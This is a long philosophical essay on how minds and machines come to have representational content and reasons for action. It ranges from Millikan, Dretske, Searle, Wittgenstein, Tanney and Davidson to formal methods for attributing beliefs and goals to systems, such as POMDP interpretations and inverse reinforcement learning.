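| What the state might mean | Frog snaps at a pellet | Frog snaps at an edible beetle |
|---|---|---|
| A fly is there | Mistake | Mistake |
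| Frog food is there | Mistake | No mistake |
| Something small, dark and moving is there | No mistake | No mistake |
| A dark patch is moving across the retina | No mistake | No mistake |

On Millikan's theory, the state that triggers a frog's tongue represents frog food rather than a patch on the retina. The tongue and the system that controls it helped the frog's ancestors survive by getting them food, and they could do this only when the state matched the presence of food.

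The choice is much less clear if we look at what the state indicates. In a pond where the only small, dark, moving things are edible insects, the state indicates small, dark, moving things, insects and food all at once. Dretske discussed the same difficulty using bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

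In 1986, Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Such a creature has no fixed list of nearer signs that its state could be about instead. He later seems to have dropped this requirement for content in general, but he still thought that only learned content could explain behaviour. On that view, even if the frog's inborn state has content, that content is not the frog's reason for snapping.

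Karen Neander objected that Millikan's answer would make the content of the frog's state too specific. A fly did a frog no good if it was infected, or if a crow was standing nearby, so by its reasoning the state should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the frog's eyes could have the function of producing a state with that content only if they were sensitive to signs of infection and crows.

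A story by Paul Pietroski is harder to answer. Colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that puts them into a new state when they see red. They enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from predators in the valley, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the state is about the absence of predators. It seems much more natural to say that the kimu see something red and like it.

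Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that no existing theory solves this indeterminacy and proposes a new version of the selection-based approach. Dennett thinks there is nothing to solve, as with the coin-detector. His view seems acceptable for the frog, because it is hard to see what a more exact answer would explain unless frogs, like Bennett's fly-catching animal, did something else that showed whether they wanted food.

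### Searle's room and the robot reply

If these theories are right, a computer needs links to the world before its symbols can be about anything. John Searle considered a proposal of this kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he also imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer does only what he does in the room.

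According to the robot reply, the Chinese room lacks understanding because it is cut off from the world. On this view, the computer would understand if we put it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about, hammer nails and eat.

Searle answered that this reply concedes his main point, because it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the world as well as on the program. He also thought the robot would still understand nothing. He imagined himself in the robot's head in place of the computer. He shuffles symbols exactly as before, without knowing that some of them now come from the camera and that some of those he hands out move the robot's arms and legs.

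The first answer is good against anyone who thinks the program alone is enough, but Dretske and Millikan don't think so. The second is weaker because it shows that the man in the head doesn't understand, when the question was whether the robot does. Ana knows about rain even though none of her neurons do. Allen adds that Searle requires a thinker to have some awareness of how its symbols are connected to things, but that Searle doesn't make clear what this awareness is. Allen suggests looking for something testable, such as whether a system can tell when its senses are misleading it. A thermostat can't, because it responds the same way to a cold room and to someone bending its coil by hand.

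Dretske agreed with Searle that the computers of the time lacked something essential, but gave a different reason in *Machines and the mental* (1985). In passages that Dennett quotes, Dretske says that computers have no access to what their symbols mean. If the symbols have meaning only because of our purposes, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does when it manipulates them.

Sensors would connect some of the machine's states to the world independently of our purposes. Dretske thinks this is still not enough, because what the states mean must also affect what the machine does. An automatic door's sensor produces a voltage when someone approaches, and the voltage opens the door. The engineer connected the two because the voltage indicates a person, so its meaning affected what the engineer did. But it doesn't affect what the door does, since the door would open just the same if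 the voltage had come from another source. The bird is different because what C indicated changed the bird itself.

### Whether design or training could supply the history

Dennett described his survival robot to Dretske, who replied in a letter that an artefact could acquire meaning of its own but could not have it "at the moment of creation". Its states would at first have only the functions its engineers had assigned them, however well the engineers had foreseen its surroundings. After days or years of learning, some of its states might have functions of their own.

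Dennett objects that if learning can give a state a function, natural selection should be able to do the same over many generations. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. It has no idea why, but its behaviour has a purpose, which selection explains. Dretske accepted that his view rules out innate beliefs.

Dennett's argument may extend to design. One engineer might build a thousand circuits, test them in smoky rooms and keep the few that work, which is a kind of selection. Another might work out the same circuit on paper and get it right first time. Dennett would see no deep difference between the two identical circuits, but if history matters, there may be a stronger case that the first has meaning of its own.

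In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022), Patrick Butlin defends the requirement of learning on the grounds that, without it, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. But they may fail to qualify for some other reason. A thermostat that had learned its one response by trial and error would hardly be a better candidate for belief, because it would still do only one thing.

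Training is more promising than design, because it changes a system in response to what its states indicate. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it assigned a probability to every category. An algorithm then compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network's weights. Pictures of pandas came to produce a distinctive pattern of activity inside the network, which came to produce the answer "panda". Training linked the pattern to this answer because the pattern correlated with pictures of pandas, so AlexNet seems to meet Dretske's conditions. Butlin takes this as an objection to the conditions, since AlexNet pursues no goal and is not naturally described as an agent.

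He proposes that an agent must have learned to do things for the sake of their later effects. AlexNet could not learn this, because its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, makes it possible. DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari games using only the screen and the score. After each move, it corrected its estimate of the move's value by an amount based on this error:

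error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the move just made, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best next move. The factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and opening a door earns nothing but leads to a coin worth 10 points. Once the system's estimate for taking the coin reaches 10, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The system therefore raises its estimate for opening the door, and comes to open doors because they lead to coins.

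Butlin accepts that history matters even when behaviour is the same. If engineers trained a second network to copy DQN's moves from labelled examples, it might play identically, but he would not call it an agent, because its training would have rewarded it for matching the examples, whatever the moves led to. He would still call DQN an agent if its engineers switched off its learning, because its past learning would still explain its moves.

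Even if training gives a system a history, it may not settle what the system's states are about. AlexNet encountered pandas only as arrays of pixels, so the state it enters in response to a panda picture might be about pandas, pictures of pandas or a certain pattern of pixels. If we say it is about pandas because the people who wrote the labels meant pandas, its meaning is partly borrowed from them. Fodor raised the same problem about teachers. If a pupil has learned to apply a symbol to dogs but would also have applied it to a fox during training, only the teacher's intention seems to make it mean "dog" and not "dog or fox".

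A robot that learns from the consequences of its own movements comes closer to the bird. Suppose it falls into a few holes and learns to steer round them. Its engineers gave it a penalty for falling, much as evolution gave the bird a dislike of foul tastes. One of the robot's internal states now controls its steering because that state indicated holes during the robot's own learning. On Dretske's account, it is hard to see what more the robot would need to have a simple belief about holes.

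The engineers could then copy the first robot's program into a second robot, which would avoid holes equally well even though it had never encountered one. Millikan could say that the copy's state is about holes from the start, because she allows a state to get its function from what earlier states of its kind did. Dretske required learning within the individual's own lifetime, so he would have to deny this or treat the two robots as one learner.

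## The view that surroundings make behaviour intelligible without causing it

On Dretske's and Millikan's accounts, surroundings matter because of how they affected a creature or its ancestors. But surroundings can also determine what something is without acting on it, as a husband's death makes his wife a widow. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that surroundings often matter to the mind in this way.

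Wittgenstein imagines sitting in his room and hoping that someone will bring him money. He asks whether one minute of this would still be hope if we cut it out of its surroundings. In a society without money, nobody could have that hope, whatever went on in them during the minute. He makes a similar point about a coronation. Placing a gold crown on a king's head is a solemn act, but if gold were the cheapest metal and people found its shine vulgar, the same movements might look ridiculous.

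What comes before and after can matter too. We can say that a man felt violent pain for a second, but it sounds odd to say he felt deep grief for a second. Wittgenstein describes grief as a pattern that recurs, with variations, in people's lives. If a man's signs of sorrow and joy switched with each tick of a clock, they would not form that pattern. Whether a man is grieving at noon therefore depends partly on what he does afterwards, which can't cause anything at noon.

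A critic could reply that his later behaviour is only evidence of an inner state he was already in at noon, as a rash may be evidence of an earlier infection. This seems right for pain but is less convincing for grief, because it is hard to describe a state that would be grief whatever came next.

### A piece of wood and a knight

A woman picks up a piece of wood carved like a horse's head and moves it two squares forward and one to the side. If she is playing chess, she has moved her knight, but if she is dusting the board, she has only moved an ornament. If nobody had invented chess, she could make the same movement, but she could not move a knight, however hard she tried.

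The rules of chess make the movement of a player's hand a move in a game, much as the law makes a signature on a contract a promise to pay, but they don't cause the movement. The practice of chess does have effects on the player, since she had to learn the game from someone. But that learning only explains how she became able to play, and what counts as playing still depends on the rules.

The game also gives her reasons for her moves. She may have moved the piece to attack the queen, which explains her movement only to someone who knows what a queen is in chess. Wittgenstein thought we understand actions in general against such a background. In a remark that Browne (2018) uses as an epigraph, he says that our judgement depends on "the whole hurly-burly of human actions" and not on what one man is doing now.

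### Tanney's burning building

Julia Tanney, a philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, holds that to give someone's reason is to put what they did in a context that makes it intelligible. In *Reasons as non-causal, context-placing explanations*, she contrasts this with the causal explanations of the hard sciences. In *The Primacy of the Mental in the Explanation of Human Action*, Buckareff and Zhu (2009) quote her main example before criticising it. A woman runs out of a building, and we wonder why. When we learn that the building is on fire, we are satisfied without needing to know anything more about her state of mind.

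Sometimes we do mention what the woman knew or failed to realise. Tanney thinks this helps to show how her action made sense, and doesn't describe a hidden event that caused it. Robb (2014), in *Rules, Reason, and Self-Knowledge*, notes that Tanney accepts that people have inner episodes of thought, and that these sometimes cause what they do. She doubts only that such episodes are important for understanding one another.

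If we ascribe beliefs to make sense of what people do in their circumstances, differences inside them should not affect which beliefs we ascribe. Tanney (2004), in *On the Conceptual, Psychological, and Moral Status of Zombies*, argues that it would be unprincipled to deny mental states to creatures that behave, and would continue to behave, exactly as we do. She appeals to how we ordinarily defend our descriptions of people, without assuming that mental states are nothing but behaviour.

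Philosophers imagine zombies that behave as we do but are not conscious. A zombie can pick out and describe the things around him, so we would normally say that he sees them. If someone insists that he can't see, Tanney replies that we no longer understand what "see" means. Robb points out that believers in zombies could accept that the zombie sees and deny only that seeing feels like anything to him. This objection is about consciousness, so it doesn't affect Tanney's claim about beliefs and reasons.

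Tanney applies the same argument to Swampman. According to Tooming's *Julia Tanney, Rules, Reasons, and Self-Knowledge* (2013), she also thinks that his behaviour is enough to justify our usual moral reactions to him. Wittgenstein's examples complicate this. He says that the whole history of an incident justifies a man's shame at something he intended. If surroundings include the past, Swampman's surroundings differ from Davidson's even when they are in the same room. If he blushes about an insult that Davidson gave someone last year, nothing in his own life makes sense of the blush. Tanney could accept this about shame and still say that Swampman puts on a coat because it is cold, since the weather is enough to make sense of that.

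### Reasons as facts

The fire in Tanney's example is a fact about the building. Jonathan Dancy argued in 2000 that a person's reasons are typically facts of this kind, not mental states. In a passage that Buckareff and Zhu quote, he says that even a cursory look at the reasons we give shows that some mention the agent's psychology and others do not. On their reading, Dancy still thinks a full explanation has to include the agent's mental states. The fire is the woman's reason for leaving, but she couldn't have acted on it without being aware of it.

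John McDowell argued that facts can move people to act without a separate desire. A kind man may see that his friend is upset and go over to comfort her. On McDowell's view, seeing the situation this way can be enough to move him, and we need not add that he wants to be kind. McDowell still explains the action by how the man sees the situation, so his view is less radical than one that explains it by the friend's distress alone.

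Davidson held that the world causes our sensations, which cause beliefs but can't justify them, because only something with content can justify a belief. McDowell disagrees, as Lynch explains in *Triangular Normativity* (2017). He thinks that when our senses don't mislead us, we take in the fact that things are a certain way. On his view, if a cook sees that the milk is boiling over, that fact is itself her reason for believing it, and she doesn't have to infer it from a sensation.

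McDowell supports this view by pointing out that a belief is correct or incorrect depending on how the world is. Lynch finds this argument incomplete, because the world could determine whether a belief is correct without giving the believer a reason for it, just as the winning numbers determine whether a lottery guess is right without giving anyone a reason to make it. Davidson's theory of triangulation was meant to give a different explanation of why we can call beliefs correct or incorrect at all. Lynch argues that it can't explain this, and ultimately sides with McDowell.

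### Davidson's challenge

If reasons are facts in a person's situation, the person will usually have many of them but may act on only one. Davidson made this point central to *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). According to *Reasons and Causes*, a 2014 review, most philosophers then thought that reasons were related to actions logically, not causally. Davidson's essay did much to reverse that view.

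Davidson accepted much of what Wittgenstein's followers said. When we learn that someone saw his action as repaying a debt or playing a knight's gambit, we understand its point in a setting of rules and conventions. But the setting contains both the reason and the action, so describing it doesn't tell us whether the person acted *because* of that reason.

Davidson took an example from A. I. Melden, who thought that causes were irrelevant to understanding actions. A driver coming to a turn knows that he ought to signal and that he can do so by raising his arm. He raises it. In this setting we may say that he has signalled, but we haven't explained why his arm went up. He might have been waving to a friend on the pavement.

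Davidson's solution has two parts. First, the driver must have a "primary reason", Davidson's term for a favourable attitude to actions of a certain kind together with a belief that this action is of that kind. In this case, the driver wants to signal and believes that raising his arm will do so. Second, this primary reason must cause him to raise his arm.

Some critics objected that beliefs and desires cannot be causes, because they are lasting states and causes are events. Davidson replied that we often name a state as a cause, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. He added that there is usually an event as well, such as a driver noticing that his turn is coming up. He also denied that redescribing an action is an alternative to giving its cause. Calling an injury a burn, for example, redescribes it by indicating its cause.

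Causation is not enough, though, as Davidson himself showed ten years later. Brewer retells his example of an exhausted climber who is holding her partner on a rope. She wants to be rid of the weight and realises she could let go. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her belief and desire cause her to drop him, but they are not her reason for it, because she doesn't do it intentionally. Davidson's view therefore needs an account of the right kind of causation.

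### George's walk

Tanney (1995), in *Why Reasons May Not be Causes*, answers that Davidson has given no good reason to bring in causes. She thinks his examples seem to need them only because they leave out so much detail. A blog post, *why reasons aren't causes* (2009), illustrates her answer. George could do with getting fitter, but he goes for a walk only because he hopes to meet Georgina, whom he fancies. When we ask why his fitness wasn't one of his reasons, we learn that he also has an essay to write, which matters more to him than getting fit but less than meeting Georgina. We have found the reason he acted on by comparing the strength of his reasons, without mentioning causes.

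This works well for George's case, which includes an essay, but not every case does. Suppose that a manager dismisses a worker who is often late and who has just announced that she is pregnant. Either fact might have been enough for the manager to dismiss her. Tanney says that we can sometimes go by the reason a person gives, but this manager has a motive to lie. Tanney also argues that Davidson wants too definite a connection between reasons and actions. Perhaps there is sometimes no fact about which reason a person acted on. A court would be slow to accept this about the dismissal, even though it is easy to accept about a walk.

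To find out, the court might ask whether the manager had kept other workers who were late just as often, and what the manager would have done if the worker had not been pregnant. Tanney could include the answers in a fuller description of the circumstances. But on many theories of causation, facts about what would have happened otherwise are what make one thing a cause of another. Tooming raises this difficulty and notes that Tanney seems to count something as a cause only if it falls under a law without exceptions. On a broader notion of cause, her fuller description may include the cause she wanted to leave out.

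Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects that saying reasons are causes does nothing to explain how we find out which reason someone acted on. This is a fair point about evidence, but Davidson wanted to know what makes it true that someone acted on one reason and not another. An answer to that question need not tell us how to find out which reason it was.

Robb offers a more modest defence of inner causes. Something has to move George's legs and guide them round the puddles, and rational standards can't supply the energy. Scientists may find that inner representations best explain these movements, even if George's friends aren't talking about representations when they say that he went out to meet Georgina.

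### Jane and the false alarm

Buckareff and Zhu argue that reasons are mental states, and that every explanation by reasons includes them, if only implicitly. They think the question of whether these states are causes distracts from this point. In their example, a fire alarm is ringing and Jane is running for the door. "The building is on fire" explains both the ringing and the running. But the alarm responds to one kind of thing in one way, while Jane can respond to reasons of all kinds, and what she does depends on how she takes the world to be.

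Two people in the same surroundings can also act differently, and so can one person at different times. Suppose Juan eats meat at a steakhouse, then becomes a vegetarian and doesn't eat meat when he goes back. The restaurant is the same, so to explain the difference we have to mention what he now believes and wants. Tanney could treat his change of diet as part of the wider context, but that context would then include facts about Juan's mind as well as his surroundings.

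Buckareff and Zhu also cite studies by the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues on how people explain intentional behaviour. About 20% of the explanations gave only the background to a person's reasons, such as "because she is a drunk" for a trip to the pub. Buckareff and Zhu count the other 80% as citing mental states. But that 80% can't settle the dispute, because it includes answers such as "because it is secluded" for why Juan bought a house in the country. Malle's group classifies this answer as a belief with the words "he thought" left out, but Dancy would say that Juan's reason is a fact about the house. Even when people do say "he thought", Tanney can reply that they are making sense of what he did, not describing a hidden state.

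False beliefs are a better test. Suppose someone is testing the alarm and there is no fire. Jane runs out exactly as she would in a real fire. We can't say that she ran because the building was on fire, so we say that she thought it was. She would have thought the same in a real fire, so her belief seems to be what really explains her running in both cases.

Those who hold that reasons are facts have several replies. One is that Jane ran because the alarm was ringing, which is a fact and a good reason to leave. This doesn't help if she only imagined the ringing. Dancy held that a consideration can be someone's reason even if it is false, so Jane's reason was that the building was on fire, although it wasn't. That fits how things looked to Jane, but it is strange to explain an event by something that was not the case. Tanney replies that such cases are special and depend on the ordinary ones.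 We can understand why someone would run from a fire that isn't there because we understand why people run from real fires.

*Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* describes a lion hunting a buffalo. If the buffalo is upwind, it won't catch the lion's scent, so the lion crouches in the grass. The wind's direction doesn't explain this by itself, because the lion might have failed to notice it, so we also have to mention how the lion perceives the situation. But a lion that usually got such things wrong would starve. An animal can act for goals, and so have perceptions that guide it, only if it mostly succeeds.

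False beliefs therefore show that what an agent does always depends on how it takes things to be. But we may still have to understand how agents deal with the facts before we can understand what it is to take things to be a certain way.

### Stout's adaptive process

Rowland Stout builds a theory on this last thought. He agrees with Davidson that explanations by reasons are causal, but denies that they are fundamentally about beliefs and desires. In the main example of *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (Stout 1991), Boris returns a jacket because he can't afford it. Most philosophers would divide this explanation into two steps, in which Boris believes he can't afford the jacket because he can't, and returns it because of that belief. Stout calls this move the internalist shift, and thinks it is a mistake to treat the second step as the basic one.

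On his view, an action results from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is objectively rational. Suppose a woman waters a plant so that it won't die in a drought. She stops if the drought breaks, and fetches water from the river if the tap runs dry. Her behaviour keeps changing to match what would actually save the plant, and this makes it right to say that she is acting to save it.

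Stout's order of explanation is the reverse of the usual one:

Davidson: beliefs and desires → explanation of action → purposeful behaviour

Stout: explanation of action by facts → purposeful behaviour → beliefs and intentions

He reverses the order because he thinks a person's intention depends on what they would do in an indefinite range of situations. We therefore couldn't identify an intention without already understanding purposeful behaviour.

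Stout also argues against those who think that reasons only put actions in context. We may be able to put an action in context without mentioning causes. But someone who asks why it happened wants to know what made it happen, and giving the agent's reason often answers that question. Stout thinks that philosophers such as Georg Henrik von Wright denied that reasons explain actions causally because they assumed that facts could affect actions only through beliefs. Since beliefs can be false, they concluded that there was no causal link between facts and actions.

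A defender of Stout could explain mistakes as failures of a process that usually works. If Boris has misread his bank statement and can afford the jacket after all, we mention his belief to show where the process departed from the facts. But suppose Boris won the lottery an hour ago and hasn't heard. He can now afford the jacket, yet the process hasn't failed when he returns it. Stout needs to limit the process to facts available to Boris, and it is hard to identify these without mentioning what Boris has seen or heard.

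Stout's process operates while the agent acts, whereas Dretske's structuring causes lie in the past. We can test for Stout's process by changing the circumstances. Swampman would apparently have such a process on his first day, since he would water a plant as sensibly as Davidson would.

### Causal concepts

In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson went further than he had in 1963. He thought that everyday talk about the mind relies on causes more than science does, which is almost the reverse of what people often suppose. For example, Jones sees that a bush has a bird in it only if the bird causes him to believe so. Smith remembers having ale at lunch only if drinking it caused his belief that he had it. Wanting something is partly a disposition to bring it about.

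As sciences advance, they replace concepts of this kind. We may at first say that salt dissolves because it is soluble, which means little more than that water causes it to dissolve. Once chemists can describe which features of salt make this happen, they no longer need the word "soluble". Davidson thought that "belief" could not be replaced in this way. We identify people's beliefs partly by what it would be reasonable for them to think and do, and physics has no standards of reasonableness. Descriptions of people's beliefs and physical descriptions of people can therefore be only loosely connected, and in Davidson's view the everyday idea of a cause connects them.

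Tanney and Davidson agree that we explain people by finding them reasonable. Tanney concludes from this that the explanations are not causal, but Davidson thinks it shows why they need causal concepts.

Tanney's own example supports Davidson on one point. Suppose the woman ran out of the building to catch a bus, just as a fire started unseen in the basement. The fire would have made running sensible, but it wasn't her reason. A fuller description would mention the bus, as Tanney recommends, but it would also have to imply that no smoke, alarm or warning had reached her. A fire can't be someone's reason for leaving unless she could have learned of it through some causal route.

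The causal route to an action need not start from the reason itself. Ana takes her umbrella in the morning because it will rain this afternoon, and that rain can't cause what she does before it falls. But the clouds that will bring the rain also led to the forecast she heard. We can therefore accept that facts are reasons, deny that these facts are always causes, and still hold that explanations by reasons are causal. Queloz's *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism* proposes a settlement along these lines, in which both sides agree that reasons are not causes. On this view, the rules of chess make a movement a move without causing it, while the explanation of why the player made the move is causal.

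### What an artificial system would need

These views set different conditions for saying that a machine acts for reasons:

| View | What the system would need |
|---|---|
| Tanney | Behaviour that makes sense in its circumstances and would continue to do so, whatever is inside |
| Dancy | Awareness of facts that count in favour of what it does |
| Buckareff and Zhu | Mental states that represent the world and let it respond to reasons of all kinds |
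| Stout | A causal process that adapts what it does to what is objectively rational |
| Davidson | Beliefs and desires that cause what it does in the right way, and a history of contact with the world |

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a website reads in a log at midnight that a server has crashed, and restarts it. Its instructions also tell it to restart that server every midnight. Either the crash or the schedule would make sense of the restart. On Tanney's view, we should look at more of the circumstances, such as whether the instructions put crashes ahead of routine tasks. Stout would ask whether the agent would have tried something else if restarting had not helped. Davidson would ask whether the crash or the schedule led to the restart, provided that the agent had beliefs at all. Engineers could investigate Stout's and Davidson's questions by changing the log or the time and running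 the agent again.

Buckareff and Zhu consider it an open question whether modern computers behave flexibly enough for us to say that they act for reasons. But they accept Descartes's idea that reason is a universal instrument, useful in every kind of situation. By that standard, an agent that could only restart servers would be more like the fire alarm than like Jane.

Tanney's argument about duplicates applies only to creatures that behave exactly as we do, so it doesn't settle whether a system that converses as we do but otherwise lives very differently has beliefs and reasons. Having a place in a human practice isn't enough to give a system reasons either. A chess program in a tournament counts as moving knights because the organisers treat its output as moves, but this doesn't show that it has reasons for those moves.

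Wittgenstein's remarks on hope suggest a more demanding condition. He says that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but he asks whether it can also believe its master will come the day after tomorrow. He connects hope with a complicated form of life that only creatures with a language can share. A language model can write that it hopes someone will bring it money. But if it has nothing to buy and no debts to pay, it lacks most of the surroundings that make those words an expression of hope when a person says them.

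## Whether behaviour alone can fix what a system believes and wants

Tanney would ascribe beliefs and reasons to anything that behaves exactly as we do. We would know roughly which ones to ascribe, because we already interpret one another. But with an unfamiliar machine, an interpreter may have little to go on except its behaviour. Dennett's example of the lectern suggested that many pairs of belief and desire will fit the same behaviour. Researchers in AI have since proved how widely this holds and what an interpreter must assume to narrow the choice.

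### Policies and attributed environments

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) build a mathematical counterpart to Dennett's intentional stance. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else has built. At each step the robot receives one of a finite number of sensor readings and performs one of a finite number of actions. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each next action after every possible history of readings and actions. A theorist who knows the policy therefore knows far more than anyone could observe, including what the robot would do in situations that never arise.

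The theorist then describes an imaginary environment, which takes in the robot's actions and sends back sensor readings. It also produces a signal of success, which the robot cannot see. Call the robot's policy π and the imaginary environment ε. The theorist may attribute ε to the robot if no other policy π′ would do better there:

P(at least one success | π, ε) ≥ P(at least one success | π′, ε) for every π′

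The robot then behaves as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed there. The attributed environment need not resemble the real one. For example, a robot that sweeps a kitchen floor in neat rows might also be following the best policy for searching a minefield.

An attribution fits every robot if success in the imaginary environment is certain whatever the robot does, because every policy is then optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that any policy that never chooses at random is also the only optimal policy for some environment, such as one in which the robot can no longer succeed once it departs from that policy. A brilliant chess program has an attribution of this kind, but so does the lectern when it is interpreted as wanting to stay where it is. Being optimal for some environment therefore cannot distinguish agents from objects like the lectern.

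Even two sensible descriptions of a system can attribute different beliefs and goals to it while predicting exactly the same behaviour. Suppose a robot's first move has a 90% chance of succeeding and taking it to room X. If the move fails, the robot ends up in room Y, which looks the same. In X, pressing button A would bring a second success, and in Y, pressing button B would bring a first. Only one success counts, so the robot should press B, although it is probably in X. We could say that the robot assumes it has failed so far and so believes it is in Y. Or we could say that it believes it is probably in X but does not care about succeeding twice.

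McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot be used to determine which attributions are better. It also does not account for how a thinker represents a fact. Believing that a jar contains seven biscuits is different from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the two count as the same belief under the framework.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require an interpretation to explain a system's inner states as well as its behaviour. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, rewards depend on a system's actions and on a hidden state of the world, about which its sensors give only partial information. An interpretation assigns to each inner state of the system a probability for every hidden state. It is consistent if these probabilities change with each new sensor reading according to Bayes' theorem,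 the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The system's actions must also be the best ones given those probabilities.

As Biehl and Virgo stress, a consistent interpretation need not be correct. Whether a machine has one depends only on the machine itself, so we may be able to interpret it as reasoning perfectly about a world very different from its own. Internalists may like this, because exact duplicates will always share their consistent interpretations. But a machine can have many consistent interpretations, so its inner workings still do not determine a single set of beliefs. The consistency requirement also does not exclude Block's look-up machine. The machine's place in the recordings preserves the whole conversation so far, so an interpreter can assign to each place whatever probabilities that conversation would justify.

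### A controller in a cold room

Suppose a controller turns on a heater whenever its sensor reads "cold" and leaves it off whenever the sensor reads "warm". The room is cold half the time, and the sensor is right 90% of the time. Heating in one period does not affect the next. We want to interpret the controller as knowing all this and as wanting to heat the room only when it is cold. Let heating be worth 1 when the room is cold and −*c* when it is warm, and let leaving the heater off be worth 0. What value of *c* should we ascribe to the controller?

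After a reading of "cold", the room really is cold with a probability of 0.9. After a reading of "warm", it is cold with a probability of 0.1. The controller's policy is therefore optimal if

- heating is worthwhile after "cold": 0.9 − 0.1*c* ≥ 0, so *c* ≤ 9
- heating is not worthwhile after "warm": 0.1 − 0.9*c* ≤ 0, so *c* ≥ 1/9

The controller's behaviour is consistent with wasted heat mattering to it anywhere from a ninth as much as needed heat to nine times as much.

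Now let the share of cold periods move to 80%, and later to 20%, while the controller's policy stays the same. If its beliefs about the share follow each change, the conditions become:

| Share of cold periods | Heating after "cold" is best if | Not heating after "warm" is best if |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | *c* ≤ 9 | *c* ≥ 1/9 |
| 80% | *c* ≤ 36 | *c* ≥ 4/9 |
| 20% | *c* ≤ 9/4 | *c* ≥ 1/36 |

Only values of *c* from 4/9 to 9/4 satisfy all six conditions, a much narrower range than before. But this assumes that the controller's beliefs change to match the share of cold periods in each environment. If it still believes that half of all periods are cold, its policy remains optimal for any *c* from 1/9 to 9, and the two new environments don't narrow the range. A controller this simple keeps no record of how often the room has been cold, so it would behave the same way whatever the share of cold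 periods.

Larger changes can make the assumption harder to maintain. With shares of 90% and 10%, only *c* = 1 fits. With 95% and 5%, no value fits, because *c* would have to be at least 19/9 and at most 9/19. A controller that still kept its policy could not have both a fixed goal and beliefs that followed the change. An interpreter could insist that its beliefs did follow and that its goal changed with the climate, but nothing in the controller would support this.

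A responsive controller would reveal much more. Suppose that, once the share of cold periods passes 90%, it starts heating even after a reading of "warm". Once the share falls below 10%, it stops heating even after a reading of "cold". Assume that it knows the share and chooses optimally, and let *r* be how reliable it takes its sensor to be. The odds that a period is cold, before any reading, are 9 to 1 at the upper switch and 1 to 9 at the lower one. At each switch, heating and not heating must be equally good, so

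9 = *c* × *r*/(1 − *r*)

1/9 = *c* × (1 − *r*)/*r*

Multiplying the equations gives *c*² = 1, so *c* = 1. Dividing the upper by the lower gives *r*/(1 − *r*) = 9, so *r* = 0.9. From the two switches we can infer both what the controller wants and how far it trusts its sensor. Varying the environment narrows down which beliefs and wants we can attribute to a system only if the system responds to the variation.

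### Inferring goals from several environments

In reinforcement learning, a system starts with rewards and arrives at a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a policy to the rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much observing an agent in more environments can reduce the ambiguity about its rewards. Some ambiguity will always remain. Multiplying every reward by ten, or adding five to each, never changes which choice is best, but this is only a difference in units. An agent that is indifferent to everything could also behave in any way, so no observation rules out indifference.

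The rest of the ambiguity arises because the agent has not yet faced choices that would resolve it. Suppose that a mouse always takes the shortest route through a maze to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls so that visiting y requires a detour. If x is then eleven steps away and y only four, and the mouse goes to y, the experimenter also learns something about how much it likes each.

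Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere needs very few experiments to find out what an agent wants. Choices between pairs of states reveal the agent's favourite and least favourite states. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state and taking a gamble that leads to either the favourite or the least favourite. The odds at which the agent switches show where that state lies on the scale from least favourite to favourite. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. About 27 experiments would place 1,000 states to within 1% of the full scale.

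The result assumes that the agent acts optimally in each new environment, just as the controller had to for us to learn anything from it. If a mouse kept to its old route through y because it hadn't noticed a new shortcut to x, the experimenter would mistake its ignorance for a preference for y.

### Why simplicity does not remove the ambiguity

People often fail to act optimally even when they know their surroundings well. Someone who keeps buying cigarettes may want to smoke, or may want to stop and be weak-willed. To allow for this, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R says what it wants. The planner p, which includes all its skills and biases, turns R into a policy π:

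p(R) = π

An interpreter who knows only an agent's policy has to infer both its reward function and the planner that turns that reward function into the policy. But any reward function fits any policy, because some planner will always produce that policy from it.

One might hope to exclude such planners by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. They find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

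- The agent wants nothing and just follows the policy.
- The agent wants at each moment to do exactly what the policy prescribes, and does it.
- The agent wants not to do what the policy prescribes, and always does what it least wants.

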